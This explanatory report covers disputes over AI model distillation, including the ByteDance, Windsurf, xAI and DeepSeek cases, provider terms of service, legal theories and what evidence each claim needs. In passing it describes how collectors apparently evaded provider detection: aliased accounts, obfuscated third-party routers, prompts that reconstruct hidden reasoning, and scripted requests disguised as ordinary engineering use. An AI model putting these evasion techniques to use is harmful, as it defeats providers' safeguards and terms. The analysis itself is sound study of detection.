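# What distillation disputes between AI companies show about detecting hidden model training

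## What distillation is, who forbids it and what has to be proved

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. Anyone who can send the teacher questions and save the answers can collect the training data, without access to the teacher's internals. Companies that sell access to strong models therefore forbid customers to train rival models on the outputs, and since 2023 several of them have accused other companies of doing so anyway. A government worried about another state's AI programme faces much the same detection problem, usually with less evidence, and these commercial disputes are the nearest thing to a public record of how such detection works in practice.

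Suppose a company wants a model that writes better code. It draws up 10,000 programming tasks, sends each one to another company's stronger model, and stores the answers. Each request and its response count as one exchange, the unit providers use to measure suspected distillation. The company can then test the returned programs and discard those that fail, leaving, say, 8,000.

Training on those 8,000 pairs then works like ordinary language-model training. Given a task and the opening of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the student's parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes likelier. For a task x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the procedure lowers the quantity

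−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over every token of the answer. After enough pairs the student writes code more as the teacher would, including on new tasks that resemble the old ones. A developer who owns both models can go further and match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each step, which carries more information per answer. An outside customer usually gets only the text.

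### Three uses of a teacher

Imitating finished answers is the simplest use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two others in its blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

One method is to have the teacher write out reasoning. A model working on a hard problem often produces a long intermediate text before its answer, called the reasoning trace, which many providers hide or summarise. A customer can seek similar text by giving the teacher a finished answer and asking it to write, step by step, the thinking that might have led there. Anthropic reports prompts of this kind. The result is a reconstruction and may differ from what the model did the first time, but it can still serve as training material because it gives the student a worked solution rather than only an answer.

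The other use is grading. In reinforcement learning a model makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour likelier. Automatic tests can score a program that either runs or crashes. They are no help in deciding whether an explanation is clear or a design sensible, so the developer needs a judge, and a strong model with a written rubric can be that judge. Anthropic describes requests that put Claude in this role, known as a reward model. (The same post mentions a further variation, in which the teacher writes the tasks for reinforcement learning.)

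Grading differs from imitation in two ways that matter for detection. If the student attempts each of the 10,000 coding tasks eight times and the teacher grades every attempt, the provider counts 80,000 exchanges, compared with 10,000 for imitation. A raw count of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a student learned. The student also trains on scores and may never see any text the teacher wrote, so its output will contain much less of the teacher's phrasing for a test to detect.

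Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic points out that AI labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and a lab that owns both teacher and student needs nobody's permission. According to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), even the US security agencies that accuse Chinese companies of malicious distillation call the technique legitimate and useful in research. Showing that a model learned from another model therefore does little to establish wrongdoing until we know which model was the teacher and on what terms its owner provided access to it.

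### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs, but the restrictions differ in ways that change what an accuser has to prove.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, forbid using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid extracting output by automatic means. The company with 10,000 coding tasks would more likely use the programming interface (API), where a business agreement applies. The May 2025 version of that agreement forbids customers to use output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Customers may, however, use output to train models that classify or organise data, provided they keep those models in-house, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

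Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026, use similar wording. They prohibit using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" and attempting to extract or replicate the underlying models.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further and forbids anyone to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, even if the model is not a competitor. The policy applies to developers, to customers who use Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and to the end users of other firms' products. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also bar developing competing products, and give training machine-learning models as an example. Its Commercial Terms for businesses bar using the service "to train competing AI models", according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.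 The same clause appears in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, so it also binds customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud.

Chinese providers have no common position. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which took effect for users in mainland China on 12 November 2026, prohibit unauthorised use of the service to develop "models that may compete with the Service". Databricks, a data company that offers Moonshot's proprietary Kimi models to its own customers, spells the ban out: they may not use the outputs to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" a competing system. DeepSeek (2025) does the opposite. Developers on its platform may use outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)". (The licences of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another matter again.)

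The same 10,000 tasks, collected and used in the same way, could thus be a permitted use of DeepSeek's model but a breach of Anthropic's policy. If the teacher model belonged to OpenAI or Google, permission would depend on whether the student competes with that company. This depends on the customer's product, which the company may be unable to learn anything about from the requests.

### What the bans are worth in law

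All these bans are terms of a contract. A customer who accepts them and then trains a rival model breaches the contract, and the provider can close the account, claim damages or ask for an order to stop. Under the OpenAI agreement, disputes go to arbitration, which is normally closed to the public, although OpenAI may go to court for an injunction against unauthorised use. Each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which might be a few hundred dollars for 10,000 coding answers. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a provider that can prove the customer knew what it was doing could recover far more than one that can prove only the breach.

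A contract also binds only the parties to it. Someone who finds a model's answers on a public website, or buys them in a dataset, may have promised the provider nothing. If the account holder used a false name or an intermediary, the provider has to link the account to the company that trained the student before it knows whom to sue. Providers still rely on contract. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that Anthropic complained of violated terms in February 2026 and had announced no lawsuits.

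The other legal theories would cover more cases because they don't require the accused to have agreed to anything, but they are much less certain. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Distillation Allegations Reveal AI's Uncharted Legal Frontier* describes training competing models on a model's outputs as largely untested in court, and each theory has clear weaknesses.

Copyright infringement is the copying of protected expression without the owner's permission. US law protects works by human authors, and model-generated text may not have a human author. Even if some rights exist, the provider may no longer hold them. OpenAI assigns its customers all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, and ConductAtlas records the same assignment in business terms dated January 2026. Google says it won't claim ownership of generated content. Anthropic also assigns its rights, but its consumer terms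 do so only for users who comply with them. Anthropic could therefore argue that a distiller never received the rights, though its clause also includes "if any". US AI companies defend their own data collection as fair use, as Lichtenberg notes, so a company that sued over training on its outputs would have to explain why its own training on other people's writing is different.

To steal a trade secret is to acquire, by improper means, information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A model's parameters fit that description well, but its answers are hard to call secret when any paying customer can buy them. The provider would have to argue that the distiller used thousands of answers to piece together something that is secret, perhaps the model's hidden reasoning or its capability as a whole. It would also have to show that the means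 were improper. US trade-secret law generally treats reverse engineering as lawful, but OpenAI prohibits it by contract and defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Whether breaking that contractual ban makes the means improper could decide a case.

In a criminal case, the state has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Breaking a website's terms is not a crime by itself, so prosecutors would look for something more, such as stolen payment cards, false identities used to obtain a service, or a break-in to a computer system. They could also charge theft of trade secrets, but they would then face the doubts about whether outputs contain any secret. The most likely criminal case is probably about the fraudulent accounts, and prosecutors could win it without proving that anyone trained a model.

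### Four links of proof

"They distilled our model" sounds like one claim. It contains four, and an accuser needs separate support for each:

- Access: a particular organisation, and not somebody else, sent the requests.
- Collection: that organisation gathered the responses as training material, as opposed to reading them or using them in a product.
- Use: somebody trained a particular model on those responses.
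- Effect: the training mattered, in that the student would have been noticeably worse without it.

The evidence comes from three places. Provider-side evidence consists of the requests, accounts, payments and network addresses that the company serving the teacher model can see. Much of it is request metadata, which is everything that accompanies a request except its text, such as the time, client software and account details. This is the best evidence of access, and Anthropic relies on it for attribution, which means assigning activity to a named organisation.

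Provider-side evidence can also support an inference that someone is collecting outputs. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt is harmless when sent once, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill, a reasonable explanation is that someone is building a dataset. The provider cannot see what happens to the responses after they leave its servers.

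Model-side evidence comes from testing the suspected student. An investigator might look for the teacher's habits of wording, or for an unusual response that the provider planted. Such evidence can help show that the student was trained on the teacher's outputs, but it is weak evidence of access, because a student can pick up text from popular models on the open web without its developer opening an account.

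Human and documentary evidence includes leaked files, insiders' accounts, admissions and sworn testimony. It can bear on any of the four links, and it may be the only good evidence of effect, since only the developer is likely to have compared versions of the student trained with and without the teacher's data. Its drawback is that it depends on someone choosing to disclose it or a court ordering them to.

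Even the best logs may not show what a company did with a model's answers. Suppose that, in the example of the 10,000 coding tasks, the requests came from an account in the company's own name, paid for with its card, from its office network, and the metadata point to two engineers on its model-training team. The company could not seriously dispute that it accessed the model. But the engineers may have been benchmarking, which means running a competitor's model through a test set to compare it with their own. They may have trained an in-house classifier, which OpenAI's agreement permits. They may have collected the answers for a new model, found that these didn't help, and dropped them. Or they may have trained the model that the company released the following spring. The provider could receive the same 10,000 requests in all four cases, so its logs would be identical.

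Suppose, using invented numbers, that the provider is 99% sure the company had access. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the company was collecting training data if it had access, and a 60% chance that a released model learned from the data if the company collected it. The probability that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 42%. If there is then a 50% chance that the data made a real difference, the probability that the full accusation is true is about 21%. Better logs could raise the first figure to 100%, but that would barely change the final probability.

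Evidence about access can make innocent explanations less likely. An engineer running benchmarks has no obvious need for hundreds of false accounts, or for written-out reasoning on every task. Such signs should raise the estimated probability that someone was collecting outputs for training, perhaps by a lot. But they don't show whether anyone trained a model on those outputs, or which model it was.

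How much has to be proved depends on who is asking. A provider deciding whether to close an account can act on access and a strong suspicion of collection. A company claiming damages for a rival's success would also have to prove use, and probably effect. A government that wants to know whether another state is building AI capability from model outputs has little interest in whether anyone broke a contract. It needs evidence of use and effect, which is the hardest to find, and the other state may never release the student model for outsiders to test. In the commercial disputes, the accuser holds the logs and the accused often puts its model on sale. What can a government that may have neither advantage learn from those disputes?

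## Cutting off known customers, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut off or restricted several companies they knew to be customers. Nobody disputed that these companies had access to the models, and any disagreement was about what they had done with the answers. In most cases the provider never accused the customer of distillation, and acted because the customer was a competitor or because of who owned it.

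### ByteDance, December 2023

In 2023 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was building its own language model under the code name Project Seed. That December Alex Heath of The Verge reported, citing internal documents, that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of development, including training and evaluation. Project staff regularly hit their request limit, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Suspends ByteDance's Account After It Used GPT*. Heath had also seen discussions on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform, about how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization".

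In response, OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated. In NDTV's *OpenAI Suspends ByteDance's Account Over Use Of GPT*, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal". That is hard to reconcile with staff hitting their limits. Possibly most of ByteDance's use went through Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Heath reported, and Felix meant only the requests OpenAI served itself. If so, OpenAI saw only a small part of what ByteDance was doing, even though it knew ByteDance was a customer.

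ByteDance admitted some of it, acknowledging that it had used GPT-generated data to label training material early in the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*. It told the South China Morning Post, in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, that this work had ended in April 2023 and that its engineers now used the API only "to a very limited extent", for tasks such as benchmarking. The Verge, however, reported that the order to stop using GPT-generated text came a few months before December, around the time ByteDance released the model in China through its Doubao platform, as a CNN story carried by KTVZ noted. If so, staff may have kept using the text almost until release.

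Together, the leaked documents and the admission are good evidence that GPT output was collected and that at least some use was made of it. They don't show how much GPT's labels shaped the released model, which could have been a great deal or hardly at all. OpenAI suspended the account only after a journalist had obtained the documents, and Felix gave no sign that OpenAI's own monitoring had found the problem.

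### Anthropic's restrictions in 2025

In early June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models. News reports had said that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, a startup with an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that those reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

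Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access because of competition. Kaplan did not allege that anyone at Windsurf had trained a model on Claude's outputs, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed OpenAI's purchase. Limited capacity can't fully explain the decision, because competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models from launch day, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf found other computing providers for the older models but had to ask its users to supply their own access keys for Claude Sonnet 4.

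Two months later, on 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms of service. OpenAI replied that it had used the API for benchmarking and safety improvements, which it described as standard in the industry (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

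The two companies were partly talking about different uses of Claude. Nulty complained about engineers using it for help with programming. Wired, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically tested it on coding, writing and safety prompts. Neither use is distillation. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid using Claude to build a competing product, so it could object to engineers writing GPT-5's code with Claude even if none of Claude's answers were used for training. Anthropic published no examples of the requests and no count of them.

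Anthropic also said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Both companies therefore accepted that testing a rival's model is legitimate. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's staff had gone beyond such testing, and the public statements don't show whether they had.

The third measure applied to a whole class of customers. Anthropic already refused service to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but a Chinese company could still buy Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic closed that gap on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates.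 The Financial Times thought the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic mainly cited national security, arguing that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It mentioned distillation only as something such customers "could also potentially" do, and named no company that had done it.

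An ownership rule lets a provider cut off customers without proving what they intend to do with its model. Anthropic doesn't have to work out why a Singapore subsidiary wants 10,000 coding answers if company records show that a Beijing parent owns 80% of it. But the rule also shuts out a Chinese-owned design studio that has never trained a model. And it depends on customers giving their real names, which a company trying to distill Claude has good reason to hide.

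### xAI, a customer of both

The fullest evidence about a known customer concerns xAI, the maker of the Grok models, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. In January 2026, its engineers found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, the coding tool they used to access it. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". The journalist Kylie Robison obtained the memo, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* reports that Wu expected productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models.

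The reason given for cutting off xAI was that it was a competitor, as in the Windsurf case. But later that year, six people involved with the work told Grace Kay, for *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* in The Information, that xAI had long sought to use Claude to develop its own products and had continued after the cutoff. xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months, according to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. After January, its engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI.

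The accounts of six participants strongly support the claim that xAI collected and used Claude data, though they reached the public through a reporter and without request counts or files. If anything, they suggest that the data had a modest effect, since Kay describes xAI as still bringing in outside help to catch up with Anthropic in coding. That doesn't prove the data did little, because xAI had other reasons to fall behind. Kay also reports that four leaders of the coding effort left within months and that an employee accidentally deleted training data, which set the company back two to three weeks.

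The evidence about xAI's use of OpenAI's models came from Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. He first called distillation a general practice among AI companies, then conceded that xAI had "partly" done it, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk admits xAI used OpenAI models for Grok training*. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also reports the admission.

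This is about as strong as evidence of use gets, because the head of the company testified under oath, against the company's interest, and identified the owners of both the teacher and student models. But "partly" could mean a few thousand answers in a minor dataset or a large share of the training material, and the reported testimony does not establish which versions of Grok were involved or whether using OpenAI's models improved them. OpenAI also got this evidence by luck, in a lawsuit Musk had brought over a different issue.

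OpenAI soon relied on the admission. SpaceX had bought Cursor for $60 billion, and on 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, proposing 12 November as the final day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing Musk's testimony and an earlier contract that it said Twitter had broken after Musk bought it. Both complaints concerned other companies that SpaceX now owns, and OpenAI offered no evidence that anyone had misused its models through Cursor. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, which left little time for any misuse under SpaceX to come to light. According to IDC (2026), developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, but Cursor would not get future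 models.

OpenAI also described the testimony a little more strongly than the news reports do. OpenAI said Musk admitted that xAI had violated the terms of service, whereas in the reports he admits to distillation. The violation probably follows, because OpenAI forbids training competing models on its outputs, but that is a conclusion about a contract, and Musk could have disputed it without retracting any of his testimony.

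Anthropic, meanwhile, continued to supply Cursor. It had also become one of SpaceX's largest customers. Under agreements made in May 2026, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison. By October, Musk was announcing that a new product, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). The company that six insiders say trained on Claude's outputs was planning to build on Claude again nine months after losing access, so commercial ties are a poor guide to which companies have distilled others' models.

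### Outputs that arrive with an acquisition

Buying Cursor may also have given SpaceX model outputs that it never requested. SpaceX's AI division published a description of its training data for the European market, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), and updated it on 12 August 2026 to cover Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6's additional training used "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor's users work with models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so a record of their work could easily contain code that Claude or GPT wrote. SpaceX does not say whether it removed such code.

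If it did not, Grok 4.6 was trained partly on rivals' outputs, and Anthropic and OpenAI had no suspicious requests to find. The requests came from ordinary developers who wanted help with their programs, and someone else later decided to train on the answers.

The same document shows that a formal disclosure can reveal little about distillation. Asked which models generated its synthetic training data, SpaceX named its own Grok 4.3 and unspecified "other models". The form's second question covers a developer's own unreleased models as well as other companies' models, so readers can't tell from the answer whether SpaceX distilled other companies' models, or how much.

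### Why a known name is not enough

Suppose an AI company's account sends a rival's model 15,000 requests about programming. (The numbers here are invented.) Those requests could come from running a benchmark of 1,000 problems five times on each of three versions of the model, from 200 engineers each asking for help 25 times a day for three days, or from a team collecting one answer to each of 15,000 training tasks.

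The provider can identify the benchmark by counting distinct prompts, because there are only 1,000 of them. Engineers are harder to tell from collectors, since almost every prompt is new in both cases. Engineers tend to paste in their own code, ask follow-up questions and take breaks. A script that works through a list of tasks sends prompts of similar form at a steady rate. These differences help detect a careless collector, but a careful one can take its tasks from real engineering work and spread them over the day.

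The company can also save the responses its engineers receive. A session in which Claude finds and fixes a bug is good training material for a coding model, so the same requests can provide both coding help and training data. A company can reuse benchmark answers in the same way, though a few test problems make a small dataset.

This is why the leak from ByteDance, the insiders' accounts of xAI and Musk's testimony mattered so much, since each came from people who knew what had happened to the answers afterwards. No such witness came forward when Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, so the public had only Anthropic's claim that the use broke its rules and OpenAI's reply that every AI company does the same.

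## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

In the DeepSeek case, OpenAI had to identify its customer before it could argue about what the customer had done. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at a reported fraction of the cost. OpenAI made allegations about DeepSeek that same month, and again in April 2025 and February 2026. The allegations became more detailed each time, but none included request logs or account records that an outsider could check.

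### What Microsoft saw in autumn 2024

In autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, noticed people pulling a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. They believed those people might be linked to DeepSeek and told OpenAI. Bloomberg reported this in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (29 January 2025), citing anonymous people familiar with the matter.

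On Bloomberg's account, Microsoft observed that somebody had received an unusually large volume of responses from OpenAI's API. The rest is inference. Microsoft believed the recipient may have been linked to DeepSeek, but the sources did not explain whether that belief came from payment details, network addresses or something else. Bloomberg's word "exfiltrating" suggests a break-in, but an API user ordinarily receives only answers to requests. The sources thought the activity could have breached OpenAI's terms or been a way round its limits on how much data a customer may take. Either could be true without anyone having trained a model on the responses.

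Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which draws on Bloomberg and the Financial Times. This became public only after DeepSeek had released V3 in December and R1 in January, and after technology shares had lost almost $1 trillion in value on 27 January. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, took him to mean evidence that OpenAI held. If so, Sacks endorsed OpenAI's claim as a government official without providing a second source for it.

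OpenAI was more careful. It told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, but in its reply to Sacks's remarks it mentioned only "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", which it was still reviewing. In another statement, it complained about Chinese companies "and others" without naming DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give details when Nolan asked.

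So one to four months passed between the observation and the first public report, depending on when in the autumn Microsoft noticed the activity. A provider has good reason to block accounts and keep quiet, since the collector may learn from publicity how it was detected. But R1's success brought the matter into the open, and the public might never have heard about those accounts if the model had been mediocre.

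### The House committee's report

The accusation became more specific on 16 April 2025, when the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. It wrote that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid through international banking channels that hid their identities. The committee cited no document for these details. Its members had met US industry leaders, who expressed "high confidence" that this had happened.

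The most useful part is a passage that the House Select Committee on the CCP quoted from a letter by OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got round the guardrails on its models to extract reasoning. It had also found them using its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. And it had noticed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in R1 that resembled those of its own models. (OpenAI thought that DeepSeek had probably used open-weight models to make synthetic data as well.)

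Requests to grade and filter training data are better evidence of intent than the extracted reasoning. OpenAI wrote only that the reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, which would be true whoever had collected them. But a customer who wants a training example cleaned has to paste it into the prompt and explain what to do with it, so the request reveals the purpose. If OpenAI described those requests accurately, somebody was preparing data for a model, though not necessarily for R1.

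Outsiders cannot check the description, because the committee's footnote for the letter reads only "Document on file with the Select Committee". The committee also stated its finding with varying confidence. Its section heading refers to "potential" distillation, and its conclusion calls distillation "highly likely". The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states without qualification that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". "Unlawfully" is also a stretch, since the only rule the committee quoted on distillation was a clause in OpenAI's terms of use. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

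### The February 2026 memorandum

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters saw the memorandum and quoted the two sentences that add the most to the case.

OpenAI reported that people using accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had been developing ways to reach its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". A router is a service that forwards a customer's request to an AI provider. OpenAI then sees the router's account and network address rather than the customer's, and if the request has already passed through another intermediary, the router may not know who the customer is either. OpenAI also stated that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" automatically.

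The routing is evidence about access, and the concealment makes an innocent purpose less likely. An innocent purpose is still possible because OpenAI does not offer its service in China, so an engineer there who only wanted help with a program would also need an intermediary. The claim about code concerns collection, and it depends on the phrase "for distillation", since almost every API customer writes code to send requests. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported how OpenAI knew the purpose. OpenAI could have inferred the purpose from the requests, found the code somewhere or heard from an insider. It wrote that it had "observed" the routing but that it "know[s]" about the code, and it described the code as accessing US models in general. OpenAI's own logs would not cover other companies' models, so some of this knowledge may have come from elsewhere.

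Bloomberg also reported, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2026), that the routing claim came from an internal review and that OpenAI had complained about networks of unauthorised resellers. Neither news agency reported how many accounts or exchanges were involved, or when the activity took place. OpenAI called the methods "new" and DeepSeek's efforts "ongoing", so at least some of what it described probably happened after R1 came out in January 2025. Outputs collected in late 2025, for example, could have helped train a later DeepSeek model but not that version of R1.

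OpenAI declined to comment further, and DeepSeek again did not immediately respond, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*.

Others have since repeated the accusation with less doubt than OpenAI expressed. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. Microsoft had declined to comment to Bloomberg, and OpenAI had qualified its claim with "may". In written testimony for an April 2026 hearing of the same House committee, Mahmood (2026) stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek's own paper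 described using external data. External data need not be another company's outputs, and DeepSeek has given its own account on that point.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave that account during peer review, after referees asked about OpenAI. Nature published the reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), on 17 September 2025. Judging the reply requires knowing how DeepSeek says it trained the model, which DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes at length.

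DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained to continue text, and first made an experimental version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program scored each attempt, mainly on whether the final answer was right, and the training procedure compared it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

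Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the 16 scores. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The calculation uses no text from a teacher model. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on reasoning and general text, including about 800,000 supervised examples. To score helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own V3 model had compared.

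A teacher model from another company could have contributed to the cold-start examples or the general text. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on disclosure, looked at both. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as having explored "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" for the cold-start data. CRFM accepted that the Nature paper clarifies which models, such as V3, generated synthetic data. But it gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, noting that the description of the step from V3 to R1 is still incomplete.

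DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). In the paper's supplement, which Stanford CRFM also quotes, they wrote that V3-Base, R1's base model, learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They said they had not "intentionally" included OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the last stretch of pretraining, when developers often switch to their best data. But they conceded that some web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have learned from these indirectly.

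This denial covers copied reasoning and deliberate additions to the base model's data. As reported, it does not cover OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI models to grade responses and filter training data. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it used V3 to judge helpfulness and fixed rules to score reasoning tasks, which makes an outside grader unlikely in those steps. However, R1 also reused general training examples from V3, and an OpenAI model might have graded or filtered those, so both companies could be telling the truth.

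Peer review couldn't settle OpenAI's accusation. Referees can judge whether a method would plausibly produce the reported results, but they can't audit R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, in Springer Nature Research Communities, calls the R1 paper's disclosure of training data "opaque".

### Why accident and intent look alike

What DeepSeek conceded could be an innocent explanation for any resemblance between its models and OpenAI's. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, and a developer that collects text from the web will pick up some of them.

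A GPT-written answer has the same effect on a model whether DeepSeek's crawler found it on a forum or DeepSeek bought it through the API, as long as it comes up at the same point in training. Someone who tests the finished model can therefore show at best that it learned from text that OpenAI's models wrote, not how DeepSeek got that text.

Quantities don't show whether DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs either. V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of them came accidentally from OpenAI's models (the percentage is invented), that would be 14.8 billion tokens, about 150 times as much as a deliberate collection of 100,000 answers at 1,000 tokens each. The deliberate collection could still matter more, because developers use such data late in training, when a small set of examples can change how a model answers. An outside tester sees only the combined result. V3 sometimes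 calls itself ChatGPT, for example, which could come from either source.

Such resemblances are therefore only weak evidence of deliberate distillation. If a deliberately distilled model would show GPT-like phrasing 95% of the time, and a model trained only on web text would show it 80% of the time, then finding the phrasing should raise an investigator's estimate of the probability of deliberate distillation from 50% to about 54%.

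Reasoning patterns could be much better evidence. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, so the web can't have contained much of it. o1 had also been available for only about three months when DeepSeek released V3. If R1 reproduced a peculiarity of o1's hidden reasoning, it probably wouldn't have come from web pages. But in the passage that the committee published, OpenAI did not describe the patterns or name the model they came from. Reinforcement learning might also produce similar patterns in separate models. DeepSeek-AI reports that during training R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often while reconsidering its steps, although nobody had trained it on examples of reasoning.

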